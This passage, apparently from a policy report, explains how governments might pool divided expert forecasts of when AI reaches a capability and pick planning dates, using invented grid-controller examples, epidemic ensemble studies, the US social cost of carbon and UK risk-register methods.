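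The third body consists of officials. A defence law of December 2025 ordered the Pentagon to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025) names most of the members by office, including the second-ranking officers of the armed services and the Pentagon's chief financial officer. The committee must analyse forecasts, over several time horizons, of the technologies that could lead to AGI, and develop a strategy for adopting and overseeing such systems.

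| Body | Who chooses the members | Who controls the text | What agreement means |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| International AI Safety Report | Governments and international organisations nominate the advisory panel | The chair and the expert contributors | Experts have joint discretion over the content |
| UN scientific panel | The UN General Assembly | The 40 members | Broad consensus, with no need to endorse every point |
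| Pentagon steering committee | The law names most offices, and the Secretary of Defense can add others | The Deputy Secretary of Defense submits the report | The law sets no rule |

The two scientific bodies overlap. Bengio chairs one and co-chairs the other, and four of the UN panel's 40 members, including him, co-wrote the safety report. If both bodies reach the same conclusion about the pace of AI, a planner should give that less weight than agreement between two unconnected groups.

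The scientific bodies also do not set a planning figure. The UN panel's mandate is to inform policy without prescribing it. Its summary cites a finding that the length of certain software tasks AI can complete doubles every four to seven months. The members may well all accept that range, but its two ends lead to very different forecasts for 2030, as the earlier projections showed.

The Pentagon committee is better placed to choose a figure, because its members can act on one. But the law reserves no seats for independent forecasters and does not require the committee to collect forecasts privately. If members give their forecasts openly, a junior member may hesitate to give a date that the Deputy Secretary of Defense, who co-chairs the committee, has just dismissed.

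The committee's report to Congress is due by 31 January 2027, and the Pentagon must publish the unclassified part. The committee's legal authority ends on 31 December 2027, so unless Congress extends it, another body will have to take over responsibility for any baseline the committee produces.

The committee could still adopt the parts of the other procedures that it lacks. An outside facilitator could collect private forecasts from a dozen evaluators in an afternoon, with staff from AI companies present only as proponents. The generals and admirals would then have a range of dates and could spend their meetings deciding what to prepare first.

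## Combining divided forecasts into one distribution

The formula used to combine a panel's private forecasts can change the result considerably, even when the forecasts stay the same.

Suppose the chief scientific adviser's panel splits evenly over when an AI system will pass the grid control test. Half the panel predicts a median wait of about 3 years and the other half about 15. Both camps use a lognormal distribution, which means that the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve, with a standard deviation of 0.5 on that log scale. Each camp is therefore 80% sure that the wait will fall between its median divided by 1.9 and its median multiplied by 1.9. That range is 1.6 to 5.7 years for the early camp and 7.9 to 28.5 years for the late camp, so the two ranges don't overlap.

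### Averaging probabilities

The linear pool is a weighted average of probabilities. If F₁(t) is the chance that the first forecaster gives to arrival within t years, and w₁ is that forecaster's weight, then:

F(t) = w₁F₁(t) + w₂F₂(t) + …

Each camp gets a weight of 0.5 here. The pool's median is 6.7 years (the square root of 3 × 15), the wait by which the two camps' probabilities of arrival average 50%. On the log scale, this is 1.61 standard deviations above the early camp's median (ln(6.7 ÷ 3) ÷ 0.5 = 1.61) and equally far below the late camp's. The early camp therefore gives a 94.6% chance of arrival by then, and the late camp gives 5.4%.

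Hardly anyone on the panel expects the AI to arrive around the combined median of 6.7 years. The early camp gives only about a 5% chance that it will take longer, and the late camp gives about the same chance that it will take less time. A minister who heard only the median would probably mistake it for the panel's shared opinion.

The range is more informative. The late camp gives almost no chance of arrival in the first few years, so the pool reaches 10% when the early camp reaches 20%. This happens 0.84 standard deviations below the early camp's median, at 3 × e^(−0.42) = 2.0 years. By the same reasoning, the pool reaches 90% at 15 × e^(0.42) = 22.8 years. The minister can at least see from an 80% range of 2.0 to 22.8 years that something is unresolved.

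### Multiplying instead

The logarithmic pool multiplies the forecasters' probability densities, each raised to the power of its weight, and rescales the result so that the total probability is 1:

f(t) = k × f₁(t)^w₁ × f₂(t)^w₂ × …

In the example, this means taking the square root of each camp's bell curve and multiplying the two together. The result is a single bell curve of the same width, centred halfway between them on the log scale, so it does not show that the panel was split. Its median is again 6.7 years, but its 80% range runs only from 6.7 ÷ 1.9 = 3.5 years to 6.7 × 1.9 = 12.7 years.

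A third method, quantile averaging, averages dates instead of probabilities. It averages the two camps' dates at the 10% quantile, then does the same at every other quantile.

| Forecast | Median wait | 80% range | Chance within 3 years | Chance between 5 and 9 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early camp | 3 years | 1.6 to 5.7 | 50% | 14% |
| Late camp | 15 years | 7.9 to 28.5 | Under 0.1% | 14% |
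| Linear pool | 6.7 years | 2.0 to 22.8 | 25% | 14% |
| Logarithmic pool | 6.7 years | 3.5 to 12.7 | 5% | 44% |
| Quantile average | 9 years | 4.7 to 17.1 | 1% | 38% |

Each camp gives a 14% chance of arrival between 5 and 9 years from now. The logarithmic pool raises this to 44%. The first probability column also matters because the emergency law takes three years to draft. If drafting started today, the chance of the AI arriving before the law would be one in four under the linear pool and one in twenty under the logarithmic pool.

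There is still a good argument for the logarithmic pool, which, as *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) puts it, takes experts seriously when they give low probabilities. A forecaster who gives an event a 0.1% chance is making a strong claim and may have strong evidence for it. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) has an example in which one forecaster says 0.1% and another says 50%. The linear pool is about 25%, almost the same as if the first forecaster had said 1%, while the logarithmic pool is about 3%.

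The forecasters may instead be overconfident. If one of them gives an outcome zero probability, the logarithmic pool also gives it zero, whatever the rest of the panel thinks. The logarithmic pool's result also depends on how the organisers put the question. If they asked only whether the AI would arrive within three years, pooling the two camps' answers would give 2.5%, whereas pooling their whole distributions gives 5%. The linear pool gives 25% either way.

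### Is the disagreement noise?

*Context-dependent representation of within- and between-model uncertainty* (Howerton, Runge and colleagues, 2023) suggests how to choose a method when nobody can check the forecasts in time. The linear pool treats each forecast as a different possible future, so it keeps the disagreement. Quantile averaging treats the forecasts as noisy estimates of one underlying distribution, so high and low estimates cancel out. The organisers should ask which description fits their panel.

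Averaging is sensible when estimates differ because of noise, as when five people estimate the length of a bridge by eye. The AI camps seem to expect different futures. They disagree about whether scaling is enough and whether AI can speed up its own development, and eight weeks of argument about AI risk barely changed either side's views in the 2023 experiment. If one camp is right about scaling, there is no particular reason to expect the AI at a date halfway between the two camps' forecasts.

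In the opposite case, every member of the panel is biased, some too early and some too late, and the truth lies in between. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of 50 years of research, cites a study in which quantile averaging beat both the linear and the logarithmic pool when the individual forecasts had large biases. Someone who thinks that technologists always forecast too early and economists always too late could reasonably prefer quantile averaging.

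When the forecast is for a date, the linear pool has another advantage, because the passage of time helps to show which camp is right. If six years pass without the AI, an outcome the early camp gave only an 8% chance, Bayes' rule lowers that camp's weight from 50% to about 8%. The logarithmic pool does not keep the camps separate, so they cannot be reweighted in this way.

The variance of the linear pool also separates two kinds of uncertainty:

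Variance of the pool = average variance within forecasts + variance between their means

In the example, the second part makes up 52% of the total, close to its share in the LEAP panel's forecasts. An owner can publish both parts so that departments know how much uncertainty would remain even if the panel resolved its disagreement.

### What the epidemic forecasts show

Most practical evidence on pooling comes from forecasts that can be scored within weeks. *Multi‐Model Ensembles in Infectious Disease and Public Health* (Shandross, Howerton and colleagues, 2026) pooled forecasts of American flu admissions from 42 models over two seasons. It scored each pooled forecast with a measure that penalises ranges for being wide and for missing the outcome, and compared it with a naive forecast.

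| Pool | Better than the naive forecast by | 50% range contained the outcome | 95% range contained the outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear pool | 27% | 57% of the time | 96% of the time |
| Median at each quantile | 20% | 48% | 81% |
| Mean at each quantile | 16% | 46% | 78% |

The linear pool won largely because its ranges were wide and one of the two seasons had an unusually large and badly timed peak. The quantile methods did better in calmer periods. Three individual models beat all the pools on this score, and the best improved on the naive forecast by about a third, but the organisers could not have known in advance which models they would be.

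Single models also tend to give ranges that are too narrow. In *Multiple models for outbreak decision support in the face of uncertainty*, individual models tended to capture less than half of the uncertainty in the combined result. The linear pool suits overconfident forecasts like these because its extra width makes up for the narrow ranges. But Howerton and colleagues note that when forecasters are well calibrated, their linear pool will be too wide unless they all agree.

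Several teams have tried to improve on equal weights. In *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts*, Frutos, Hines and colleagues (2026) weighted flu models by their accuracy over the previous two, four or six weeks. Some weighted version beat the plain median in every season, but a different one each time. In the national forecasts for 2022–23, the three weighted means scored between 2.3 and 3.6 times worse than the plain median, and also worse than the naive forecast. Frutos and colleagues suggest that the plain median may be the best choice until some weighting method consistently performs better.

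Becker, Sherratt and colleagues (2026), in *The influence of ensemble size and composition*, found much the same in European COVID-19 forecasts. Choosing the models with the best recent scores brought no particular advantage. Adding models helped, but most of the gain came by the fourth. Surprisingly, mixing different types of model had no clear effect. This is in slight tension with the advice to recruit a panel with varied opinions, but that advice is meant to represent the disagreement, and Becker and colleagues were measuring accuracy.

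A weekly flu forecast is very different from a guess about 2040, so I would not rely heavily on any one of these percentages.

Shandross and colleagues report that a trimmed linear pool did best on longer-term COVID-19 predictions, which are probably the closest match to AI forecasts. This method drops the highest and lowest probabilities at each date and averages the rest. On an AI panel, it could remove the forecasts of the only two people who expect the capability soon.

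Taking the median forecast is the most extreme form of trimming, and it works badly on a divided panel. Suppose the panel has 11 members, six in the early camp and five in the late one. The median forecaster expects to wait 3 years, but if one member moves from the early camp to the late one, that becomes 15 years. The same change moves the linear pool's median only from 5.6 to 8.0 years.

### Weighting experts by their record

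Roger Cooke developed the best-known method for giving more weight to better experts. Before the real questions, each expert answers test questions whose answers the organisers already know, giving a 5%, a 50% and a 95% quantile for each. These quantiles divide the possible answers into four bins, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true values.

Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, sets out the formulas. With N test questions, where s is the share of true values that fell in a bin and p is the share that should have:

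T = 2N × the sum over the four bins of s × ln(s ÷ p)

The calibration score C is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a T at least this large. A second score, I, measures how narrow the expert's ranges are. An expert's weight is proportional to C × I, and experts whose C is below a cut-off get no weight.

The method penalizes overconfidence heavily. Suppose two experts each answer 20 questions. Anna's bins contain 1, 9, 9 and 1 of the true values, a perfect result, so her C is 1. Ben's contain 4, 6, 6 and 4, so his T is about 12.4 and his C is about 0.006. Even if Ben scores twice as high as Anna for narrowness, she gets about 99% of the weight.

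In one set of 45 studies, Cooke's method beat equal weights 44 times. But *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) points out that the comparison used the method's own scoring formula, on the same questions that had set the weights. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) compared several methods using data from 530 experts and 580 test questions. Pooling the experts' whole distributions with equal weights and then taking the median was 46% better than averaging their medians. Using performance weights raised the improvement to 65%. Most of the gain came from asking for whole distributions, which any panel can do.

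Performance weights would be hard to set for AI, because nearly all the test questions would depend on how fast AI has been improving. A single underestimate of that pace would make an expert miss most of them. Calleo shows that related questions make well-calibrated experts look worse than they are. In three social science studies, 18 to 21 test questions carried only as much information as 11 to 13 unrelated ones. If every pair of questions has a correlation of at least 0.25, even a thousand questions carry no more information than about 15 unrelated ones.

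### Counting the same evidence twice

Forecasts can overlap in the same way. If n forecasts are equally uncertain and the errors of each pair have a correlation of ρ, their average is only as reliable as this number of independent forecasts:

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

With a correlation of 0.5, ten forecasts are worth 1.8 independent ones, and a hundred are worth just under two.

Overlap between forecasts also shifts the pooled median. Suppose the adviser pools four published forecasts with equal weights. Three have a median of 3 years, but all three extrapolate from the same company's data. The fourth has a median of 15 years. The linear pool's median is 3.7 years. If the three are counted as one forecast, the pooled median goes back to 6.7 years.

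Sarma and colleagues describe surveys, prediction sites and models of computing power as independent methods. They say the methods' common shift towards earlier dates strengthens the signal, but add that all the methods share significant limitations. The methods seem less independent than this suggests, because people who answer surveys and people who bet on prediction sites mostly read about the same new models and benchmark results. The shared shift is still evidence, but weaker evidence than three independent findings would be.

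A sensible remedy is to group forecasts by the evidence they rest on, pool the forecasts within each group and then pool the groups. An owner who disliked early dates could put all the early forecasters in one group to reduce their weight, so the owner should publish the result with and without the grouping. Forecasts should not be grouped just because they reach the same conclusion. Nine experts who each arrive at a late date from different evidence should still count as nine.

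### One extreme forecaster

If ten experts expect to wait 10 years and an eleventh expects to wait 1,000, the average wait is 100 years, which none of them expects. Larger panels do not reliably fix this. Cooke (2026) found in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts* that errors in experts' single-number forecasts look very fat-tailed, meaning enormous misses are far more common than a bell curve implies. Averages of such forecasts may never stabilize, however many experts take part.

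The problem gets worse when the event might never happen. The median LEAP expert gave a 20% chance that AGI would not arrive by 2100. If even one forecaster gives some chance of "never", the average wait is infinite.

The linear pool avoids this because it averages probabilities, which cannot exceed 100%. One expert among 11 can move the chance of arrival by any given date by at most about 9 percentage points, so it is safe to quote the pool's median but not its mean. The logarithmic pool has a similar problem because it is sensitive to tiny probabilities. If ten experts give a 50% chance and the eleventh gives one in a million, the linear pool gives 45% and the logarithmic pool gives 22%.

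### The price of a tonne of carbon

American officials publicly combined models that disagreed to set the social cost of carbon, an estimate of climate damage that agencies had previously chosen separately. Its central value has changed several times since. The amounts below are as published, not adjusted for inflation or for the year of the emissions.

| When | Central value per tonne | Main reason for the change |
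| --- | --- | --- |
| 2009 | $19 | Officials chose a midpoint between published results |
| 2010 | $21 | Method: officials ran the models themselves |
| 2013 | $37 | Mostly evidence: modellers updated their models |
| 2023 | $190 | Both: newer research and a lower discount rate |
| 2025 | None | Politics |

The Interagency Working Group on Social Cost of Carbon's *Technical Support Document* (2010) explains how the group reached $21. The group used three models, DICE, PAGE and FUND, which estimate the warming caused by emissions and the economic damage caused by warming. It gave all three the same distribution for climate sensitivity, the long-run warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. It also gave them the same five scenarios for population, output and emissions.

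The group ran each model with and without some extra carbon dioxide and took the difference in damage. It then discounted that difference, reducing future damage by a fixed percentage for each year of delay. Each combination of model, scenario and discount rate produced a distribution of 10,000 estimates, making 45 distributions across the three discount rates. For each rate, the group combined the 15 distributions with equal weights (a linear pool) and took the mean.

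| Model, at a 3% discount rate | Average over the five scenarios | Lowest and highest scenario |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DICE | $28 | $22 and $36 |
| PAGE | $30 | $22 and $40 |
| FUND | $6 | −$0.20 and $10 |
| All three, equally weighted | $21 | |

The central value fell between two groups of estimates, much like the 6.7-year wait. Every DICE and PAGE average was above it and every FUND average was below. Leaving out FUND would have raised the central value to $29. Treating DICE and PAGE as one group, with the same combined weight as FUND, would have lowered it to about $17.50. Because the models shared a climate input, their agreement about warming was partly built in and should not count as three separate findings.

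The group considered giving the scenarios formal probabilities but decided it lacked the information to do so rigorously. It then weighted them equally, which has the same effect on the average as giving each a 20% probability.

The group sensibly published a separate average for each discount rate instead of pooling the rates: $5 at 5%, $21 at 3% and $35 at 2.5%. It also published a high-damage value of $65. How much to care about people a century from now is partly an ethical question, and averaging the answers would have hidden it inside a technical number. Counting damage worldwide was also a choice. The group put the American share at 7% to 23%, so counting only American damage would have cut the $21 figure to between $1.50 and $5.

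The 2013 increase in the social cost of carbon came mainly from changes to the models. Interagency Working Group on Social Cost of Carbon (2015) still describes averages across three models at the same three discount rates. USEA's *Understanding the Social Cost of Carbon* gives the new central value as $37. The 2010 tables already included part of the rise from $21, with a value of $24 for emissions in 2015.

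In 2023, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) both adopted newer research on climate damage and lowered its central discount rate to 2%, which produced the $190 estimate. At a 2.5% rate, its estimate was about $120, compared with roughly $50 in the 2010 tables for the same year's emissions, adjusted for inflation. Roughly, the newer models and data a little more than doubled the value, and the lower discount rate multiplied it by about 1.6.

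In January 2025 a new president disbanded the working group. That May, new guidance revoked the $190 figure, as Chemnick (2025) reported in *White House bars agencies from using social cost of carbon*. The guidance, *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154, Entitled "Unleashing American Energy"* (Clark, 2025), also ended the policy of keeping one estimate for the whole government. Agencies were to put a money value on emissions only where the law plainly required it, and Clark expected such cases to be "few to none".

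Clark's stated reason was that the uncertainties were too great, and the memo lists economic growth, population, technology and discount rates among them. The 2010 document had discussed all of these and treated them as a reason to publish a range. Clark offered no new estimate of the damage. Leaving the damage out of a cost-benefit calculation has the same effect as setting it at zero, which is a much more confident claim than any of the three models supported. The decision was also fairly openly political. EPA administrator Lee Zeldin said the previous administration had used the measure "to advance their climate agenda".

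No pooling formula could have prevented that. But the working group had published results for every model and scenario, so anyone can still work out what the number would have been without FUND, or with FUND alone. The owner of an AI baseline can make the same check possible by publishing each forecast, its weight and the formula. A later government that wanted to drop the early camp would then have to show that doing so moved the median from 6.7 years to 15.

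## Choosing the planning figure from the distribution

The chief scientific adviser's pooled distribution has a median of 6.7 years, but ministers do not have to plan for the median. It is the right planning figure only if being ready a year late does about as much harm as being ready a year early, which is rarely true of emergency preparations.

### What each mistake costs

Suppose the country loses c_late for every year in which the AI exists but the preparations are not ready, and c_early for every year in which the preparations are ready but the AI has not arrived. Let F(t) be the chance that the AI arrives within t years. Suppose also that the government plans to be ready at time t and is considering delaying by one day.

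With probability F(t), the AI will already exist, and the delay adds a day's worth of c_late. With probability 1 − F(t), it will not, and the delay saves a day's worth of c_early. Delay pays for as long as the expected saving exceeds the expected loss. F(t) rises over time, so eventually the two are equal:

F(t) × c_late = (1 − F(t)) × c_early

Rearranging gives:

F(t) = c_early ÷ (c_early + c_late)

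The best readiness date is therefore a quantile of the distribution, and the two costs determine which one. Economists call this the newsvendor problem, after a seller who has to buy newspapers before knowing how many customers will come.

If the two costs are equal, the formula gives 50%, so the best date is the median, 6.7 years away. If lateness costs nine times as much, the formula gives 1 ÷ (1 + 9) = 10%, so the best date is the 10th percentile, 2.0 years away.

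The invented costs for the reserve of grid controllers produce that second ratio. An idle year costs £10 million in upkeep. A year without the reserve costs £100 million in blackouts but saves the £10 million upkeep, so each year of lateness costs a net £90 million.

Training takes six years, so the government cannot finish it by the cautious date. It should start at once, because every further delay raises the expected loss. Planning for the median date would change little, because training would still have to start within about eight months. The choice matters more for a preparation that takes two years. The government would start it now if it planned for the cautious date, but in nearly five years if it planned for the median.

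The rule also works when some forecasters think the AI will never arrive, because it uses only the chance of arrival by each date. Suppose the pooled forecast gives a 20% chance that it never arrives. If an idle year costs more than four times as much as an unready one, the formula gives a quantile above 80%. The chance of arrival never gets that high, so the cheapest plan is not to prepare.

### When it matters whose forecast is right

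The example so far gives the early and late camps equal weight. A sceptical minister might cut the early camp's weight to 20%. That would move the median from 6.7 to 12.8 years, but the 10% quantile only from 2.0 to 3.0 years.

| Weight on the early camp | Median | 10% quantile |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 3.5 years | 1.7 years |
| 50% | 6.7 years | 2.0 years |
| 20% | 12.8 years | 3.0 years |
| 10% | 14.0 years | 5.1 years |
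| 5% | 14.5 years | 6.8 years |

The cautious figure moves less because nearly all the probability in the first few years comes from the early camp. If that camp's weight is cut from 50% to 20%, the pooled probability reaches 10% when the camp's own probability reaches 50% instead of 20%, which is only a year later. Ministers who disagree about which weight is right can therefore nearly agree on a cautious date, even though their medians are six years apart.

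The cautious figure becomes sensitive to the weights once the early camp's weight falls to around 10%, because the early camp can no longer supply all of the 10% probability that sets the figure. Between weights of 20% and 5%, the cautious figure moves by 3.8 years and the median by 1.7. A cautious planner can ignore most arguments about weights, but not the argument over whether to take the early camp seriously at all.

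The cautious figure also depends heavily on the pooling formula, since quantile averaging would put it at 4.7 years instead of 2.0. The owner should choose the formula before seeing the forecasts, so that nobody is tempted to choose it for the date it gives.

### Disputed costs

Ministers may disagree about the harm from preparing too early or too late as much as forecasters disagree about when AI capabilities will arrive. Sarma and colleagues set out the usual argument for planning on short timelines. If AI arrives early and the government is unprepared, the harm will be vivid and people will know whom to blame. If it arrives late, the government will still have useful evaluation laboratories and technical staff. But preparing too early also does harm that is easy to overlook. Badly designed rules can favour large companies over start-ups, for example, and nobody can count the research projects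 that people never began.

Sarma and colleagues also warn that appeals to catastrophe can justify almost any precaution. The formula has the same weakness, because as c_late grows without limit, the quantile falls to zero and every preparation becomes due today. One safeguard is to count only the damage that the preparation would prevent. If a reserve of controllers would do nothing about an AI-designed pandemic, its c_late should exclude deaths from such a pandemic, however likely they are.

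A rough estimate of how much worse it is to be late than early is often good enough. In the two-camp example, the best date is 2.6 years away if being late is four times as bad as being early, and 1.6 years away if it is 19 times as bad, so a long debate over the ratio could change the date by only a year. Officials need a more precise ratio when being late and being early are almost equally bad, because the pooled forecast puts little probability in the gap between the camps. If being late is one and a half times as bad, the best date is 4.5 years away, but if being early is one and a half times as bad, it is 10.0 years away.

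Some costs cannot be measured on a common scale. The emergency law, for example, would let ministers override a private company, and people will reasonably disagree about how much money, or how many hours of blackout, that power is worth. Ministers can still use the formula backwards to see what trade-off each date implies. Choosing 2.0 years means accepting up to nine idle years to avoid one unready year, while choosing 6.7 means treating an idle year and an unready year as equally bad. A minister who finds the first trade-off absurd would want a later date, and one who finds the second reckless would want an earlier one.

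### What waiting can teach

The rule assumes that the government picks a date once and sticks to it. But the government can revise the date as events unfold, which makes it more attractive to delay preparations that do not take long.

Suppose new evidence will settle which camp is right a year from now. The government can start training controllers today, or wait a year and then choose the best date under the correct camp's forecast. The table gives the expected cost of being early or late, using the same invented costs and equal weights. It leaves out the cost of the training, which is the same either way.

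| Training time | Start now | Wait a year | Cheaper plan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two years | £87m | £78m | Wait, by £9m |
| Six years | £181m | £219m | Start now, by £38m |

When training takes two years, waiting can avoid many years of upkeep on an idle reserve if the late camp is right, and the country will not be very late if the early camp is right. When training takes six years, the country will probably be late anyway if the early camp is right, and waiting adds another year without a reserve.

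Real evidence is unlikely to settle the matter within a year, so these figures overstate the value of waiting. A government that starts now can also learn as it goes, and could cancel the course if the forecasters who expect later dates turned out to be right. Both points favour starting now, as long as the first year of training is cheap.

### One distribution, several dates

The best date can vary by decision even when everyone accepts the same forecast. The table applies the rule to four decisions about the grid, using invented cost ratios.

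| Decision | Costlier mistake | Quantile | Best date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reserve controllers | Being late, 9 times | 10% | 2.0 years |
| Spare generators for hospitals | Being late, 3 times | 25% | 3.0 years |
| Retraining scheme for laid-off controllers | Neither | 50% | 6.7 years |
| End of the lease on the college that trains everyday controllers | Being early, 9 times | 90% | 22.8 years |

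The college should take a long lease because an empty classroom costs only rent, whereas having nowhere to train workers the grid still needs would be a serious problem. An outsider who saw only the dates 2.0 and 22.8 might think the energy and education departments disagreed about AI, so each department should publish its quantile and its reasons next to its date.

Flood planners face the same problem with sea level. Official guidance commonly has designers plan for a greater rise for critical infrastructure than for ordinary buildings. The sea will rise by the same amount at a nuclear power station as at the housing estate beside it, but a flood at the power station would do far more damage.

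The formula for the height of a wall looks slightly different, because more height means more caution, whereas for dates an earlier one does. The best allowance is the quantile given by the cost of building a centimetre too low, divided by the sum of that cost and the cost of building a centimetre too high. Suppose the forecast for a stretch of coast is a bell curve centred on 70 cm, with a standard deviation of 30 cm. If building too low is three times as costly for the housing estate, its allowance is the 75% quantile, or 90 cm. If it is 99 times as costly for the power station, the allowance is the 99% quantile, or 140 cm. (These numbers are invented too.)

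Engineers can also leave room to change course in what they build. In *Written evidence (RSK0092)*, a submission to a House of Lords committee, the Cambridge researcher Hilton praises the Thames Estuary 2100 plan because it was designed to cope with different rates of sea-level rise. Hilton was otherwise fairly critical of British risk planning.

Preparations that are useless without each other still need a common date. The reserve controllers' date of 2.0 years assumes that the back-up rooms and the emergency law will be in place. If all three are still missing, officials should add up their costs and treat them as one preparation. Suppose the rooms cost £20 million a year to maintain and the law costs nothing. An idle year then costs £30 million, and an unready year costs £70 million, which is £100 million in blackouts minus £30 million in saved upkeep. That gives a quantile of 30% and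 a best date of 3.4 years for all three.

Lead time changes the schedule again, because rooms begun today would stand empty for four years while the controllers finished training. The government should start the training before the building, unless retired controllers can staff the rooms in the meantime.

### How Britain chooses a worst case

British emergency planners usually choose how bad an event to prepare for, rather than when to be ready for it. They do this in the National Security Risk Assessment, a classified study of the most serious risks to the country. The government released the latest edition of the assessment's public version, the National Risk Register, on 14 July 2026 (UK Government, *National Risk Register 2026*). Each of the register's 95 entries describes a reasonable worst case.

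*Preparing for Extreme Risks*, a 2021 report by a House of Lords committee, describes how UK officials produce a planning scenario. The department responsible for a risk writes the scenario after consulting its own chief scientific adviser, other departments, the intelligence agencies and industry. Expert groups review it, and the department then estimates its likelihood and impact. The government's chief scientific adviser and ministers sign off the assessment. The committee called the scenario a subjective judgement, somewhere between the most likely outcome and the worst possible one.

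That judgement is not based on a fixed quantile. In the 2026 register, the likelihood of a worst case can be anything from under 0.2% to over 25%. The quantile rule also gives different answers for different risks, so this variation is not a flaw in itself. Unlike that judgement, however, the rule requires planners to state the costs that led to the answer.

Hilton argues that officials choose worst cases partly according to what the government can cope with. According to one source, planners picked a flu scenario because it was "reasonable for the NHS to plan for". A planning figure can sensibly reflect the cost of preparation, but a scenario chosen this way is a misleading measure of how dangerous flu is. Officials use the scenarios both to plan and to compare risks, plotting them on one chart.

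The scoring system has also hidden how much the largest disasters differ. In the version Hilton examined, impact scores stopped at 5, which covered anything above 1,000 deaths or £10 billion in damage. Hilton estimated that COVID-19 would have scored 7 or 8 if the scale had continued. Capping the score for an AI catastrophe in this way would also cap c_late, so a minister who relied on the scores would prepare later than the true c_late justified.

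### From worst cases to shared assumptions

Departments can't write a separate plan for each of 95 risks, so officials score every worst case on the same seven kinds of harm, such as deaths, economic damage and loss of essential services, according to a method document from the UK Covid-19 Inquiry. They designed the scoring criteria to match the government's planning assumptions, which describe consequences common to many risks. The risks that rank highest for likelihood and impact may need their own plans, while generic plans cover most of the rest.

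A hospital needs a generator in a blackout whether a storm, a hacker or a faulty AI system caused it. The register already includes a national power outage, so a department preparing for an AI failure on the grid could reuse much of the plan for that outage. It would still need to add what a storm plan leaves out, such as the authority to disconnect the AI.

The government checks its preparations against these shared assumptions. The Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026) reports that the latest National Capabilities Assessment covered 23 kinds of emergency response. For the first time, a dedicated team also tried to find weaknesses in the assessment. A risk that contributes nothing to the assumptions does not affect the standard departments must meet.

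### The horizon and the floor

A risk's likelihood depends on how far ahead officials look. Hilton records that they shortened the assessment's horizon from five years to two in 2019. According to the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology*, the 2022 assessment looked five years ahead for accidents and natural hazards and two for deliberate attacks. Both horizons still applied in July 2026. In August, Mengesha and colleagues criticised the assessment for excluding emerging risks beyond two years, but that limit now applies only to attacks.

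The UK government says it uses the shorter horizon for malicious threats because they change quickly. AI also changes quickly when nobody intends harm, so the distinction between malicious and non-malicious risks suits it poorly. In the two-camp example, the AI has a 10% chance of arriving within two years and a 43% chance within five. The two-year figure would score 4 for likelihood, and the five-year figure would score 5, the highest score.

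Even a five-year horizon is too short for slow preparations. If a risk will first become serious in six years and controllers take six years to train, training has to start now, before the risk comes within the horizon. A risk register is reasonable for deciding what to rehearse next winter, but an education ministry can't use it to decide when to open a course.

Under the older method, officials also generally included a risk only if there was evidence of at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of it happening in the next year. For attacks, credible evidence of intent, capability and vulnerability was enough. (One passage of the document converts 1 in 100,000 to 0.00001%, which is one in ten million.) The government's guide to the 2026 register mentions no minimum likelihood. Its lowest likelihood band is anything below 0.2%, although the classified assessment may still have a cut-off.

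A floor like that would be a problem mainly if officials used only one camp's forecasts. Under the late camp's distribution, the AI has about a 3 in 100 million chance of arriving in the next year, far below the floor. Under the early camp's, the chance is 1.4%. Even if officials gave the early camp a weight of one in a thousand, the pooled chance would be about 1 in 70,000, which is above the floor. Nobody should take such tiny probabilities literally, but a planner who pools the forecasts would have to be extremely confident in the late camp to leave the AI out.

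The same document also listed too little evidence as a reason for setting a risk aside. That is a more serious obstacle for AI, because an official can reasonably say there is too little evidence to assess almost any unprecedented event. Hilton similarly complains that a floor forces officials to exclude risks based on very speculative estimates. A wide range of forecasts is still evidence, and officials can use the pooled distribution to give a likelihood without pretending that the experts agree.

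### Why it matters that AI is a "chronic" risk

The register deals with acute risks, which are sudden events that need an emergency response. The UK government instead classes the evolving impact of AI as a chronic risk, a long-term challenge that gradually wears down the economy, security or way of life. Its *Chronic risks analysis* (2025) covers 26 chronic risks.

The official method used to separate AI less sharply from emergencies. The document from the UK Covid-19 Inquiry asked departments to write a worst case for chronic risks too, as an increase in harm over a stated period. The government removed chronic risks from the security assessment in 2022. In 2023, the Cabinet Office listed AI as a chronic risk while acknowledging that it had both chronic and acute implications.

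The label suits some of AI's effects, such as a slow loss of office jobs or a steady increase in misinformation, but not a sudden emergency, such as an AI system losing control of the electricity grid. Ministers respond to the gradual effects with laws and training schemes, and don't need to convene an emergency committee.

AI itself therefore has no reasonable worst case in the register, so departments have no official version of a sudden AI failure to prepare for. At every update, they must still show how chronic risks could make acute ones worse, and the 2026 guide notes that AI can make cyber attacks faster and easier to launch. This approach works well when AI aggravates a familiar emergency, but less well when the emergency is new, because the register has no existing entry for AI to make worse.

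Mengesha and colleagues regard the National Capabilities Assessment as Britain's only current means of preparing for acute AI emergencies. Its use for this is limited as long as it tests departments against worst cases that contain no AI crisis. The simplest remedy would be to keep AI in the chronic analysis and add a few sudden AI failures to the register, with a department responsible for each. The register already has three entries for flooding because coastal, river and surface-water floods need different plans.

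The Cabinet Office is reviewing the assessment's methods, including whether to consider several scenarios for a risk, and plans to introduce changes from 2027. If it adopts several scenarios, those for AI could differ in date as well as severity. In one, the grid system might arrive in two years, with only retired controllers available, and in another it might arrive in 15 years, with a trained reserve. The energy department would then have to show what it could do in each.

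## Recording dissent so that it can be used

Suppose ministers adopt the median of the panel's pooled forecast and tell every department to plan for an AI system that passes the grid control test in 2033. Half the panel still expects it around 2029 and the other half around 2041. Departments could not act on a note beside the 2033 date saying only that experts disagree. Their officials would need to know what the other dates are, why panel members believe them and which plans each date would change.

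A dissent record sets out in writing a minority forecast, the reasons for it and what it would change. The owner of a baseline publishes or files the record alongside the baseline. Intelligence agencies, central banks and scientific committees all keep similar records, but these vary greatly in whether a reader could act on them.

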